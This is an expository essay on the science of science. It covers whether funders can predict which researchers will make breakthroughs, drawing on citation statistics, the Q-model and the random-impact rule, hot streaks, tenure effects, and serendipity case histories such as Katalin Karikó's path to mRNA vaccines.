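# Predicting which researchers will make breakthroughs

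## What counts as a breakthrough, and what predicting its author requires

Predicting which researchers will make breakthroughs means identifying people before they make major discoveries. Research funders attempt it when they award fellowships, universities when they hire, and laboratories when they decide who gets a team and a budget. Most of the evidence on how well they do comes from the science of science, a field that uses records of publications, citations, grants and careers to study how discoveries come about. In the survey essay *Data-driven predictions in the science of science*, Clauset, Larremore and Sinatra (2017) observed that the wish to foresee discoveries is present in nearly all of modern science. Clauset (2021), in *Prediction and it limits for scientific discovery*, traced this wish back some 150 years, but for most of that time good data were scarce and most people were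 content with expert judgement.

### Defining and measuring a breakthrough

A breakthrough is a result that changes what later researchers do. *A typology of scientific breakthroughs* (2020) analyzed 335 articles that report breakthroughs and found that most started from a question and agreed with the existing literature, and that paradigm shifts were rare.

Nobody can directly observe how far a result changed other people's work, so researchers rely on indirect measures. The most common is the citation count, the number of later papers that refer to a given paper, often with a cut-off such as the top 1% of papers from the same field and year. In the *Typology* sample, articles that answered an open question were cited more than articles that did not address one, so a study that equates breakthroughs with highly cited papers will undercount discoveries nobody was looking for.

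Major prizes add a field's considered judgement, but winning one is also linked to whom a researcher has worked with. *Analysis of Collaboration in CS Prizewinning with a Nobel-Turing Comparison* (2025) compared computer scientists who had won several prizes, one prize or none. For the winners, it counted only co-authors from before their first prize. Researchers who collaborated more often with prizewinners were more likely to win, and those who won several prizes had started such collaborations soonest after their first publication. This does not prove favouritism, because prizewinners may choose able co-authors.

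Expert panels can judge work that doesn't yet have prizes or many citations, but they choose their own standard for a breakthrough. *Impact of ERC-funded frontier research again confirmed* (2021), published by the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of frontier research, reports that panels reviewing completed ERC projects rated about 18% of them as breakthroughs and a further 63% as major advances. Although the ERC commissioned the review and its grantees had already won grants in a hard competition, a label that fits nearly one project in five means something quite different from a Nobel Prize.

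In *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) searched for honoured papers among 10.7 million published between 1990 and 2020. Only 63 were associated with a Nobel Prize, about one in 170,000. A randomly chosen Nobel paper had more total citations than a randomly chosen other paper 99.86% of the time. For papers linked to the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, the figure was 82.5%, where chance would give 50%. But 0.14% of 10.7 million is about 15,000, so even with the benefit of hindsight, the average Nobel paper had some 15,000 papers without the prize ranked above it.

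Some researchers hope to do better with a disruption index, which measures whether later papers cite a work instead of its predecessors or along with them. The original version is D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ), where Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, D separated Nobel papers from the rest only slightly better than a coin toss (53%), and none of the eight versions they tried did better than citations alone at that task. They point out that prizes do not go only to disruptive work, so these results don't settle whether the index is useful. For now, the measures in use are still extreme citation counts, prizes and expert judgement, and a forecast that succeeds on one may fail on another.

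### What, when and by whom

A forecaster can try to predict what a breakthrough will be, when it will happen, or who will make it, and success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

Some discoveries are expected long before they are made. Clauset arranged well-known examples on a scale from unexpected to expected, with penicillin and the cosmic microwave background towards the unexpected end and gravitational waves and the human genome sequence towards the expected end. Roberta Sinatra, a co-author of the 2017 essay, compared the search for the Higgs boson to looking for the last piece of a puzzle. Alexander Fleming's penicillin, by contrast, did not fit into a known puzzle, and Singer (2017), in *Predicting discoveries*, reports that 15 years passed before people recognised its significance.

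Timing is harder to predict, though not impossible for whole topics. Analysts at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) have built a tool that flags biomedical topics likely to produce a transformative breakthrough within two to twelve years. The tool first sorts about 18 million papers into roughly 50,000 topics, according to *Making Our Own Luck*, an account by one of the researchers. Gracia (2026) reports in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* that, for 21 past breakthroughs, the warning pattern appeared on average more than five years before the papers that announced the discovery. But he notes that this evaluation started from discoveries that had already won major prizes rather than from a population of candidate topics. It therefore doesn't show how often the same pattern appears without a breakthrough following. Other results go unnoticed for decades. *The possibilities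 and limits of using data to predict scientific discoveries* (CU Boulder, 2017) gives the example of a 1935 paper by Albert Einstein on quantum mechanics, which drew only modest citation until fairly recently.

A topic forecast of this kind does not identify who will make the breakthrough, since hundreds of people may be working on the topic and any of several groups may get there first. Even a correct prediction of the person leaves the timing unknown. Clauset lists the timing of a scientist's biggest discovery among the things that appear fundamentally unpredictable, because the most cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of publications. The timing matters for a project grant, which covers only part of a career, but not for hiring someone for life. If a funder could identify a future discoverer with certainty and paid for five years of a forty-year career with steady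 output, the grant would cover the best paper about one time in eight.

### Unequal results and unequal prospects

The case for trying to pick people rests on how unequal scientific careers are. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few extreme cases account for a large share of the total. Height, by contrast, is thin-tailed. The tallest person in a large crowd may be a quarter taller than average, but adds almost nothing to the crowd's combined height.

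*How much does performance differ between people?*, a 2021 literature review by Daniel and Todd, compares occupations by the share of total output that comes from the top 1% of people. For mail carriers it is 3.0%. Among scientists with long careers, the top 1% receive about 7% of all citations, and among start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, the top 1% account for more than 80% of the value. The figure for scientists comes from simulating a model that Sinatra and others had fitted to physicists, not from a direct count. The model covers only people who kept publishing for at least 20 years, so including everyone who left research early would change the figure.

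Many such quantities roughly follow a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve whose logarithm has the familiar bell shape. It typically arises when many factors multiply instead of adding up. The physicist William Shockley speculated in 1957 that publishing depends on eight abilities, including finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop, and writing adequately. If these abilities multiply, someone who is 25% better than a colleague at each will produce about six times as much (1.25⁸ ≈ 6), rather than the 25% more they would produce if the abilities added up. However, a log-normal distribution need not be very unequal. When the underlying factors vary little, the top 1% may hold barely more than 1% of the total.

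All these figures describe inequality *ex post*, as judged after the outcome is known. Someone choosing whom to fund needs to know about inequality *ex ante*, in what one could have expected of people beforehand. A lottery shows how far apart the two can be. Its winnings are extremely unequal, yet every ticket had the same chance. If some people buy more tickets than others, ticket purchases do predict winnings, but expected winnings are still only as unequal as the purchases. Daniel and Todd put the point in a formula. Let a person's performance be Y = X × L, where X is something measurable in advance and L is luck, independent of X. The best forecast is then

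E[Y | X] = X × E[L],

that is, X multiplied by the average amount of luck. However wild luck makes the results, the forecasts are only as unequal as X. So a trait can correlate with success in a heavy-tailed field and still not explain why a few people end up so far ahead.

Daniel and Todd concluded that science is not just a lottery, because predicted performance is heavy-tailed as well as actual results. Past citations help to predict both future citations and prizes. They relied chiefly on the Q-model, in which a paper's impact is luck multiplied by a fixed personal factor, Q. But according to their own table, if all scientists wrote equally many papers, the 1% with the highest Q could expect only about 3.1% of the citations, which is close to the mail carriers' figure and less than half of the 7% seen in results. Part of the difference comes from how many papers people write, which a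 funder can partly foresee, and part is luck. In *How much do people differ in productivity?*, a shorter summary written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Todd likewise expects differences in predicted performance to be smaller than past data would naively suggest.

### Why a good test still picks mostly the wrong people

Breakthroughs are so rare that even if researchers' prospects really differ, we may not be able to tell who will make one. The base rate is the share of a whole group that has the outcome. If 100 of 100,000 researchers will make a breakthrough, the base rate is 0.1%. Suppose a test correctly flags half of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,900. It flags 5,045 researchers, of whom only 50, or about 1%, will make a breakthrough.

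| | Will make a breakthrough | Will not | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 50 | 4,995 | 5,045 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 94,905 | 94,955 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged researchers who go on to make a breakthrough, here 50 out of 5,045, or about 1%. Recall is the share of researchers who make breakthroughs that the test flagged, here 50 out of 100, or 50%. The test is informative, because a flagged researcher is ten times as likely as an average one to make a breakthrough, but it is still wrong about 99 of every 100 people it flags. To raise precision to one half without losing any recall, the rate of wrong flags would have to fall a hundredfold, from 5% to 0.05%.

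Such a test is a poor way to choose a few researchers for large grants but a fairly good way to choose many for small ones, provided small grants are enough to do the work. A funder that awarded 100 large fellowships at random among the flagged researchers should expect to back one future breakthrough. If it instead gave small grants to all 5,045 flagged researchers, it would support 5% of the field and reach half of all the breakthroughs.

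When the outcome is common, a much weaker signal gives higher precision. Gracia cites a forecast of which research topics would grow, with a precision of 27% and a recall of 63%. Since 13.5% of all the topics grew, the forecast only doubled the base rate, whereas the imaginary test above multiplied it by ten.

How well a predictor seems to do also depends on which group supplies the base rate. Gracia tested his company's detector of emerging topics on past data, and 85 of its 120 picks succeeded. Random picks would have produced 1.8 successes if drawn from all the topics in the database, or 26.7 if drawn from the detector's own shortlist. The detector therefore did either 47 times or about three times as well as chance. Gracia rightly judges it by the lower figure, and adds that he developed it with the outcomes already known. Similarly, comparing a fellowship programme's winners with the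 average scientist flatters the programme, and comparing them with the finalists it turned down would be fairer.

Two more problems come from studying only people who have already been selected. One is range restriction, which weakens correlations within the selected group. If a department admits only students with near-perfect test scores, the scores will hardly help predict which of those students will succeed, even if they would have predicted this well among all the applicants. Statisticians try to correct for this, but the result can depend as much on the correction as on the data. Daniel and Todd mention two analyses of how strongly general mental ability correlates with job performance. The analyses used broadly the same data but corrected differently for range restriction and measurement error, and arrived at correlations of 0.51 and 0.22.

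Collider bias is a false association between two traits that appears when researchers choose whom to study based on a result that both traits helped to cause. For example, if a funder gives grants for either a strong record or a bold proposal, grantees with weak records will mostly have bold proposals, because they would not have been funded otherwise. Boldness will then seem to go with a weak record among grantees, even if the two are unrelated among applicants. The same error can occur in profiles of famous scientists.

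### Two views of selection

One long-standing view holds that a small elite does most of the work that matters, and that funders can find and back these researchers. This view is associated with the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole, who argued in 1972 that science might advance as fast with far fewer scientists. In line with this view, 80,000 Hours now advises putting a great deal of effort into recruitment and selection in fields like research, where performance is heavy-tailed and partly predictable.

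Clauset and colleagues are the best-known opponents. They accept that parts of science are predictable but worry about what happens when funders act on the predictions. Citations reflect past work, so a forecast based on them favours people and subjects that have already succeeded. Those people then get the money and attention to do more, while untried people and ideas get less. Over time, this reduces the variety that leads to unexpected discoveries. Sinatra warned in her interview with Singer that prediction from past success may be "killing novelty". Clauset and colleagues would rather fund a wide range of scientists and approaches than try to forecast individual discoveries. Their argument about variety relies on an analogy with ecology, where diverse systems cope best with uncertainty, and we can't use that analogy to estimate how many discoveries a given funding policy has prevented.

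Their doubts about forecasting itself have firmer support. The 2025 review *Predictability of Complex Systems* discusses attempts to forecast a scientist's h-index, the largest number h such that h of the scientist's papers have at least h citations each. The forecasts looked good at first, but their predictive power dropped sharply when researchers tested them only on growth in the index. An h-index never falls, so much of their apparent accuracy came from the h-index a scientist already had.

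Both sides accept that successful researchers tend to keep succeeding. Singer quotes Sinatra making this point about highly cited scientists, and Sinatra attributed the pattern to a loop of visibility, luck and positive response. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, in which early recognition attracts more recognition and resources regardless of the work's merit. A funder who backs past winners is finding talent if lasting differences in ability explain the pattern, but if the loop explains most of it, the funder is partly creating the successes that later seem to confirm the choice. Citation records alone look much the same under both explanations, so telling them apart requires cases where luck varied but ability did not.

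## How luck and ability combine in a publication record

Citation records show how much success carries over from one paper to the next, but not why some researchers keep succeeding. Shockley's idea that abilities multiply was an early attempt to explain why researchers differ so much in output. According to Wang and Barabási's *The Science of Science* (2021), he collected the publication records of staff at national laboratories such as Los Alamos and Brookhaven while managing a research group at Bell Laboratories. Most of the staff had published very few papers, while a few had published many times the average.

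### Abilities that multiply

Shockley suggested that a researcher must clear eight hurdles to publish a paper. Besides the abilities mentioned earlier, they include learning from criticism, having the determination to submit the paper, and making the changes that referees ask for. Failing at any hurdle means no paper, so the rate of publication N is proportional to a product:

N ∝ F₁ × F₂ × … × F₈

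If a researcher is 50% better than a colleague at each of the eight hurdles, instead of the 25% assumed earlier, they will publish more than 25 times as much (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6). Wang and Barabási give the example of someone who is twice as good at only three of the hurdles and therefore publishes eight times as much.

Products like this tend to be log-normal because taking logarithms turns them into sums, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve as long as none of them dominates. A log-normal pattern doesn't prove Shockley was right, though. Output that grows by a random percentage each year, for instance because some people happen to attract more resources, ends up with the same distribution.

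Multiplication also magnifies mistakes in judging people. An interviewer who overrates a candidate by 10% on each of the eight abilities will expect about twice the output the candidate delivers (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1). If the errors are independent, some cancel out, but typical errors of 10% per ability still leave the forecast wrong by about 30%. Overlooking one serious weakness, such as a habit of never finishing papers, can ruin an otherwise accurate forecast.

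Shockley's model covers the number of papers but not their quality. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton connected the two with his equal-odds rule, under which each work a person produces has about the same chance of becoming a hit. People should then have the most hits in the years when they produce the most work.

### The random-impact rule

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tested a similar idea on physicists. They started with 236,884 authors in the *Physical Review* journals and kept the 2,887 who had published for at least 20 years, with ten or more papers and at least one every five years. They measured a paper's impact by counting the citations it received from those journals in its first ten years.

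Most of these physicists published their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers because they published more papers in those years, not because their creativity faded with age. Sinatra and colleagues tested this by keeping the dates of each physicist's papers and randomly swapping the citation counts among them. If physicists did better work when young, their most cited papers would come earlier in the real careers than in the shuffled ones, but the timing was indistinguishable.

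A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of papers they published, a pattern called the random-impact rule. Papers did not gradually improve before the best one, and there was no lasting lift after it. The rule also held in six other disciplines, for solo and team papers, and for careers of different lengths. Two Nobel laureates illustrate the rule. Frank Wilczek won the physics prize for the first paper he published, whereas John Fenn published the work that won him the chemistry prize late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire.

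The rule applies to each paper rather than each year, so someone who publishes three times as many papers in one decade as in the next is three times as likely to publish their best paper in the earlier decade. The rule doesn't predict how good one person's best paper will be compared with another's.

### From pure luck to the Q-model

Sinatra and colleagues tested the simplest explanation of random timing with a model in which every paper's citation count is drawn at random from the same distribution, whoever wrote it, so scientists differ only in how many papers they publish. The model reproduced the random timing but not the differences between scientists. It failed to predict how the citations of a physicist's best paper rise with the number of papers the physicist publishes, and it couldn't explain why physicists whose best paper was very highly cited tended to have well-cited papers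 in general.

The physicist Mikhail Simkin objected to how they had tested this last point. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021), he argued that they had calculated the random model's prediction by fixing the citations of the best paper and averaging over the rest, when they should have fixed the rest and averaged over the best. When he corrected the calculation, using his own simulated data, the random model came much closer to the alternative but still fitted less well.

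The alternative is the Q-model. In this model, a scientist picks a project with a random potential p and multiplies it by a personal factor Q that stays the same for life:

impact = Q × p, or equally log(impact) = log Q + log p.

All scientists draw p from the same distribution. Very high impact usually requires both a high Q and a lucky p, but a scientist with any Q can write a paper that few people cite. In the model, every paper in a scientist's career therefore still has the same chance of very high impact, but that chance differs between scientists.

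To estimate Q, Sinatra and colleagues averaged the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts and subtracted the average luck. Using logarithms stops one hit from dominating the estimate. If a scientist has 20 papers with ten citations each and one of them rises to 1,000, total citations go up sixfold, but the estimate of Q rises by only about a quarter (100^(1/20) ≈ 1.26). Q therefore measures consistency, and a scientist with one great discovery and an otherwise obscure record would have a low Q. Three physicists in the sample had each published about 100 papers, but their Q values were 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49.

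For the physicists, the variance of log p was 0.93 and that of log Q was 0.21. A paper one standard deviation luckier than usual therefore gets 2.6 times as many citations, while a scientist one standard deviation above average in Q gets 1.6 times as many for the same luck. But p may include more than luck. *Researcher capacity estimation based on the Q model* (Forthmann, 2023) points out that p is a residual, containing everything about a paper's impact that its author's average doesn't explain. An expert who knows the project might be able to foresee some of that, even if nothing in the author's record reveals it.

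Sinatra and colleagues also checked Q against Nobel prizes. They ranked the physicists separately by Q, number of papers, total citations, citations of the best paper, and h-index, and compared how near the top of each list the laureates came. Q did best, number of papers did worst, and the other three performed about equally. The rankings used whole careers, so they mostly show that Q can be used to identify distinguished physicists after the fact, though Q estimated from early papers also beat the other measures.

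A good ranking can still have low precision. *The correlation coefficient between citation metrics and winning a Nobel or Abel Prize* (2021) counts five Nobel laureates among the 25 physicists with the highest Q, a precision of 20%, which is far above the base rate for physicists. Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, reported from the same data that the correlation between Q and winning a Nobel was "merely 0.19". But an ordinary correlation with such a rare outcome can't come near 1. If 1% of a sample wins and the scores follow a bell curve, even a perfect ranking gives a correlation of only about 0.27.

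### What the model implies for choosing people

We can use the fitted variances to work out how much a funder could foresee if the Q-model were true. The figures below are calculations from the model, not observations of careers, and we assume that all scientists write the same number of papers.

Because Q and p are independent, the variances of their logarithms add up to 0.21 + 0.93 = 1.14. Q therefore explains 0.21/1.14, or about 18%, of the variance in the log impact of a single paper. With more papers, luck averages out. The average of N papers' log impacts contains all of log Q, but the variance of the luck in it falls to 0.93/N. The reliability of the estimate, which is the share of its variance that reflects real differences in Q, is then

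reliability = 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/N).

This gives 0.18 for one paper, 0.53 for five and 0.82 for twenty. We can therefore estimate Q only roughly from a researcher's first few papers, but fairly well from the first twenty.

Forthmann tested this on 20,296 scientists from several disciplines, using a somewhat different statistical method. He found that luck accounted for about 80% of the variance in log impact, close to the 82% implied by the physicists' figures. Estimates of Q became reliable enough for research purposes (above 0.64) at seven papers, and for high-stakes decisions about individuals (above 0.81) at seventeen. Putting his variances into the formula above gives the same two thresholds. But a reliable estimate of a scientist's Q can still predict individual papers badly. When he estimated Q from half of each scientist's papers and used it to predict the citations of the other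 half, the predictions correlated with the actual counts at only 0.22.

Breakthroughs are among the highest-impact papers, so suppose a funder wants to find the scientists who wrote the top 0.2% of papers by impact. We can calculate how many of these papers come from the scientists with the highest Q, defined here as the 2.3% who are at least two standard deviations above average.

A paper in the top 0.2% is at least 2.88 standard deviations above average in log impact. One standard deviation is √1.14 ≈ 1.07, so the paper must be at least 3.07 above average on the log scale, which means about 22 times as many citations as the median paper. A scientist exactly two standard deviations above average in Q has an advantage of 2 × √0.21 ≈ 0.92 and needs luck for the remaining 2.15. About 1.3% of papers have that much luck, which is 2.2 standard deviations. A scientist with average Q needs luck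 for the full 3.07, and only 0.07% of papers have that much.

Averaged over everyone in the highest 2.3%, about 2.1% of their papers reach the top 0.2%. These papers amount to 2.3% × 2.1% ≈ 0.048% of all papers, or about 24% of the top 0.2%. So even if the funder knew everyone's Q exactly, scientists outside the chosen group would write about three quarters of the best papers. If the funder had to estimate Q from past papers, the group would contain more people who had merely been lucky, and its share of the best later papers would be smaller:

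| Papers used to estimate Q | Reliability | Share of the top 0.2% of later papers written by the 2.3% of scientists with the highest estimates |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.18 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.53 | 14% |
| 20 | 0.82 | 20% |
| Q known exactly | 1.00 | 24% |

The chosen group's prospects look better over a longer period. If the funder knows Q exactly and every scientist writes 20 more papers, about a third of the chosen scientists will write at least one paper in the top 0.2%, compared with 4% of all scientists. Measured by scientist, precision is therefore about one third and recall about one fifth.

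Modest differences in Q matter more for exceptional papers than for ordinary ones. The same 2.3% of scientists can expect only about 6% of all citations, but they write 24% of the top papers. So Daniel and Todd's low figure for the expected citation share of the top 1% by Q understates how much Q matters for finding breakthroughs.

Productivity is less useful than Q for predicting breakthroughs, although it varies more between these physicists. The variance of the logarithm of the number of papers is 0.33, so a scientist two standard deviations above average publishes about three times as many papers as the average scientist and gets about three times as many chances at a top paper. By contrast, being two standard deviations above average in Q raises the chance of success per paper about 18-fold, from 0.07% to 1.3%. Similarly, in Sinatra and colleagues' model, a scientist with a Q of about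 1.2 must write at least 100 papers to expect one with 30 citations, while a scientist with a Q of 10 who writes as many papers can expect the best one to get 250.

### Exceptions to random timing

A scientist's best papers tend to come closer together than they would if Q stayed constant and luck affected each paper independently. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found that, among 20,040 scientists, each of the three most cited papers, taken alone, followed the random-impact rule. But the top two were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as in shuffled careers.

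Liu and colleagues explained this with a model in which a scientist's typical impact jumps to a higher level for a time and then falls back. In the fitted model, 90% of scientists had at least one such hot streak, and most of these had only one. Streaks typically lasted about 3.7 years, and scientists published no more papers than usual during them. Since a streak can start anywhere in a career, the timing of the single best paper still looks random. The clustering of the top papers is firmer evidence for streaks than the 90% figure, because it doesn't depend on fitting a model to individual careers.

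A funder who relies on recent papers to judge a researcher in the middle of a hot streak will overestimate the level that person will sustain. Waiting for more evidence doesn't solve the problem, because papers take years to collect citations and the streak may be over by then.

In a later paper, *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021), Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues looked for signs that a streak was starting. They sorted each scientist's papers into topics and measured how widely the work was spread across them. Before a streak, scientists tended to work on more varied topics than usual, often in small teams. During it, they concentrated on fewer topics and worked in larger teams. When exploration was followed by concentration, the chance that a streak would begin was 19.2% higher than the baseline. The chance was lower than the baseline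 when scientists explored without then concentrating, or concentrated without exploring first.

A 19.2% increase is small for choosing people, since it would turn a 10% chance into about 12%. A funder also can't tell whether a scientist who is exploring will later concentrate. And the study doesn't show that the change of strategy causes the streak. Someone who happens to find a promising result has good reason to concentrate on it, so the discovery may come first.

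Tenure, the permanent post that US universities award after a trial period of several years, is another exception to random timing. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 US faculty members in 15 disciplines for five years on either side of tenure. Their most cited papers tended to come before it, even after adjusting for field and year. The share of their papers in the top 5% by citations also fell after tenure, although they took up more novel topics. Comparison groups of researchers not on the tenure track followed the random-impact rule.

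Tripodi and colleagues interpret this as a response to incentives, in which the pressure to win tenure brings out people's best work. But selection could produce some of the same pattern. Universities give tenure partly for successful papers, and if some of those succeeded by luck, the people who get tenure will on average have been luckier before it than after, even if they work the same way throughout. Under either explanation, a university that expects newly tenured staff to keep producing highly cited papers at the same rate will tend to be disappointed.

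The rule has also held up fairly well outside science. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, studied programmers who publish reusable software packages. They measured the impact of a programmer's work on a project by how many other packages came to depend on it. On average, the biggest hit came 0.548 of the way through a programmer's sequence of projects, slightly earlier than the 0.562 expected by chance. The difference was statistically clear because the test covered about 12,000 careers, but it was too small to help forecast a hit.

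### What Q measures

Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as a scientist's ability to turn available knowledge into papers with impact. But they estimate Q from citations, so the estimate could also reflect any other lasting advantage that raises citation counts.

Their sample contains only survivors, about 1% of the authors in the original database. These physicists had passed many rounds of selection, and scientists whose early papers were highly cited were slightly more likely to stay in academia. If people with low Q tend to leave early, Q will vary less among the survivors than among the young researchers funders must choose among. This range restriction would make the 18% too low for funders' purposes.

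Forthmann found a similar share, about 20%, in a sample with no minimum career length. But he did not adjust for the citation habits of different disciplines, so some of the variation in his estimates of Q reflects how heavily papers in a researcher's field cite each other. This pushes the share up, so the agreement between the two figures could be partly a coincidence.

Q may reflect a scientist's circumstances as well as their ability. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far it depends on education, current institution, gender or the size of the research community, and that the mathematics would be the same if it reflected such factors. They found that leaving out any one collaborator made little difference to a scientist's Q, but this doesn't rule out an effect from spending a whole career at well-known universities. A funder who only wants to predict citations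 can use Q whatever its origin, but if part of it comes from a good position, the funder could raise other people's Q by giving them the same position.

Simkin's 2021 paper goes further and produces the same pattern without any differences in talent. In earlier work, he had traced identical misprints through reference lists and concluded that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. In his simulation, 1,000 scientists each publish 25 papers of equal merit. The first citations are assigned at random. In each later round, new citations mostly copy earlier ones, and a citation is more likely to be copied if the cited scientist already has many citations in total. After 20 rounds, meant to represent ten years, over half the simulations had at least one scientist with three or more of the 25 most cited papers. If all citations were assigned at random, the chance of one scientist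 having three would be about 0.2%.

The simulation shows that consistent success in citations doesn't require consistent ability, but it doesn't show that ability plays no part. Simkin added self-citations to the model after the first version failed to match the real data. He also had all the papers appear at once, so the simulation can't show what happens when a famous scientist publishes something new. If growing fame strongly raised the citations of each new paper, scientists' most cited papers would tend to come late in their careers. Sinatra and colleagues found no such tendency, and for 95% of the physicists with at least 50 papers, Q differed between the two halves of their careers by no more than chance would explain. This is evidence against an advantage that keeps growing, unless something else, such as declining ability, offsets it. It isn't evidence against an advantage that someone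 acquires early and keeps, such as a place at a leading university, because that would look the same as talent in the data.

Simkin also notes that citations can miss great achievements. Only 6 of 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, appeared on a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was not among them. Still, the list included 27% of the Abel winners but only 0.93% of mathematicians, so citations carry some information about mathematical achievement.

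Ibrahim and Zaki tried to separate lasting advantages from temporary ones. If a programmer has a stable personal factor, the impact of any two of their works should be correlated, however far apart they are in the career. If one success merely helps the next few, the correlation should fade with distance. They therefore fitted the correlation between works k places apart with

r(k) = A + Bρᵏ,

where A is the part that never fades and Bρᵏ is momentum, which shrinks as k grows because ρ is less than 1. In their main analysis, A was about 0.25. The stable factor thus explained about a quarter of the variance in impact, somewhat more than Q does in science. Momentum was larger still, and the stable factor accounted for only about a fifth of the correlation between neighbouring works. Ibrahim and Zaki decline to call the stable factor ability, since it also includes visibility and position on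 the platform. They found no detectable change in its weight after the release of ChatGPT, but they could compare only a few hundred programmers before and after, and their data end in September 2025.

It is uncertain how much of the correlation comes from the stable factor and how much from momentum. Ibrahim and Zaki had no records for some years of which packages depended on which, so they interpolated the missing values. Interpolation makes data smoother, which can look like momentum in the fit. Without those years, the stable factor's share of the correlation rose from about a fifth to about a third in one half of the sample and to 100% in the other. The split affects how long a funder can rely on a good record. Momentum would make recent success a useful guide for a short grant, but only the stable factor would still help to predict someone's work decades after a permanent appointment.

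## How circumstances decide who makes a discovery

The Q-model uses one random number, which Ibrahim and Zaki call work-level luck, to represent everything about a paper that its author's average doesn't explain. In practice, this luck consists of particular events, such as a spilled chemical, a new instrument or a conversation with the right colleague. Case histories show how such events decide who makes a discovery, but not how often they do.

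### Kinds of serendipity

Serendipity means making an unexpected and beneficial discovery. Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, collected 118 examples, starting from the archive of Robert Merton, the sociologist who introduced the term to social science. Yaqub sorted the examples into four types, based on whether the researcher was working on a defined problem and what the discovery solved.

| Type | What the researcher was doing | What the discovery solved | Example |
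|---|---|---|---|
| Mertonian | Working on a defined problem | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear had sought heat-resistant rubber for a decade when a mixture of rubber and sulphur touched a hot stove |
| Walpolian | Working on a defined problem | A different problem | Pfizer was testing Viagra against angina when trials showed that it treated erectile dysfunction |
| Bushian | Working on no particular problem | An existing problem | Horace Wells saw a man on laughing gas injure his leg without feeling pain, and began using the gas as an anaesthetic |
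| Stephanian | Working on no particular problem | A problem that came up later | Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask, and a film inside it held the broken glass together |

The type affects what a funder could have foreseen. Goodyear discovered heat-resistant rubber by accident, but a funder who wanted it could have picked him out because he had been looking for it for ten years. Bénédictus could not have mentioned safety glass in a proposal, because he learned that flying glass injured people in car accidents only after he had dropped the flask.

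For an accident to lead to a discovery, someone also has to notice it. In 1912 about 500 people heard the chemist William Ramsay lecture and watched him pass electricity through gases he had discovered, but only Georges Claude realised that the glowing gas could become a commercial light. Some of what looks like luck is therefore ability, but one success doesn't show that Claude noticed such things more reliably than the rest of the audience.

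Access to an instrument can matter more than having the idea. The astronomers Walter Baade and Fritz Zwicky predicted neutron stars about three decades before anyone observed pulsars, which are a kind of neutron star. The physicist George Gamow predicted the cosmic microwave background two decades before its discovery. According to Yaqub, the people who made these observations had the right equipment and didn't know about the predictions. A discovery can also depend on meeting the right person. Judah Folkman's team, which was looking for substances that stop blood vessels from growing, found one of its best through a chance encounter at a conference.

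A result can also come before anyone has a use for it. When Hans Christian Ørsted saw an electric current move a compass needle in 1820, his report attracted wide interest but solved no known problem. About a decade later, Michael Faraday built on it to identify electromagnetic induction, and Samuel Morse built on it to develop the telegraph.

Sometimes the field isn't ready to accept the result. The pathologist Robin Warren saw bacteria in stomach biopsies but struggled to interest specialists, who believed that none lived there. His colleague Barry Marshall then tried for months to grow the bacteria, but the laboratory threw away culture plates after 48 hours if nothing had appeared. The bacteria finally grew when someone accidentally left a set of plates in the incubator for five days over Easter.

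These examples can't show what share of discoveries depended on an accident. Yaqub required only that a story be plausible, and Merton had noted that many were exaggerated or apocryphal. The collection also leaves out accidents that led to nothing.

### Katalin Karikó's route to mRNA vaccines

The biochemist Katalin Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman shared the 2023 Nobel Prize in medicine for their work on messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making a protein. According to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Katalin Karikó*, they found in 2005 that certain changes to mRNA's building blocks made it far more useful in medicine, which later allowed companies to make effective vaccines against COVID-19. Rockefeller University's biographical essay *Katalin Karikó* describes her path in enough detail to identify six points where a small change could have ended her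 part in the work. The last column of the table is conjecture.

| When | What happened | What could have ended her part |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Funding for her research in Hungary ran out, and she moved to a post at Temple University in Philadelphia | No offer from abroad |
| 1989 | After a spell in Bethesda, she wanted to rejoin her family in Philadelphia and needed an academic title for a green card. Elliot Barnathan, a cardiologist who was setting up a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, hired her | Barnathan setting up his laboratory a year later |
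| 1995 | Reviewers had rejected all her grant applications. The university revoked her position and offered her a lower one, which she took | Refusing the demotion |
| After 1995 | Barnathan left. David Langer, a young doctor she had trained, persuaded the head of neurosurgery to hire her | Langer doing his residency elsewhere |
| 1997 | She met Weissman, who had just joined the faculty and wanted to make an HIV vaccine | Never meeting him |
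| After 1997 | Their mRNA set off a strong immune reaction, and she decided to get rid of it | Regarding the reaction as harmless |

Karikó and Weissman met by chance in 1997. She told the Associated Press that they were photocopying research papers at the time (Medical Xpress, 2023). The last row of the table depended on her having a different goal from his. She wanted to use mRNA to replace missing proteins in patients, and inflammation would have made such a treatment dangerous. Inflammation also interferes with vaccines in some ways, but neither of them knew that yet.

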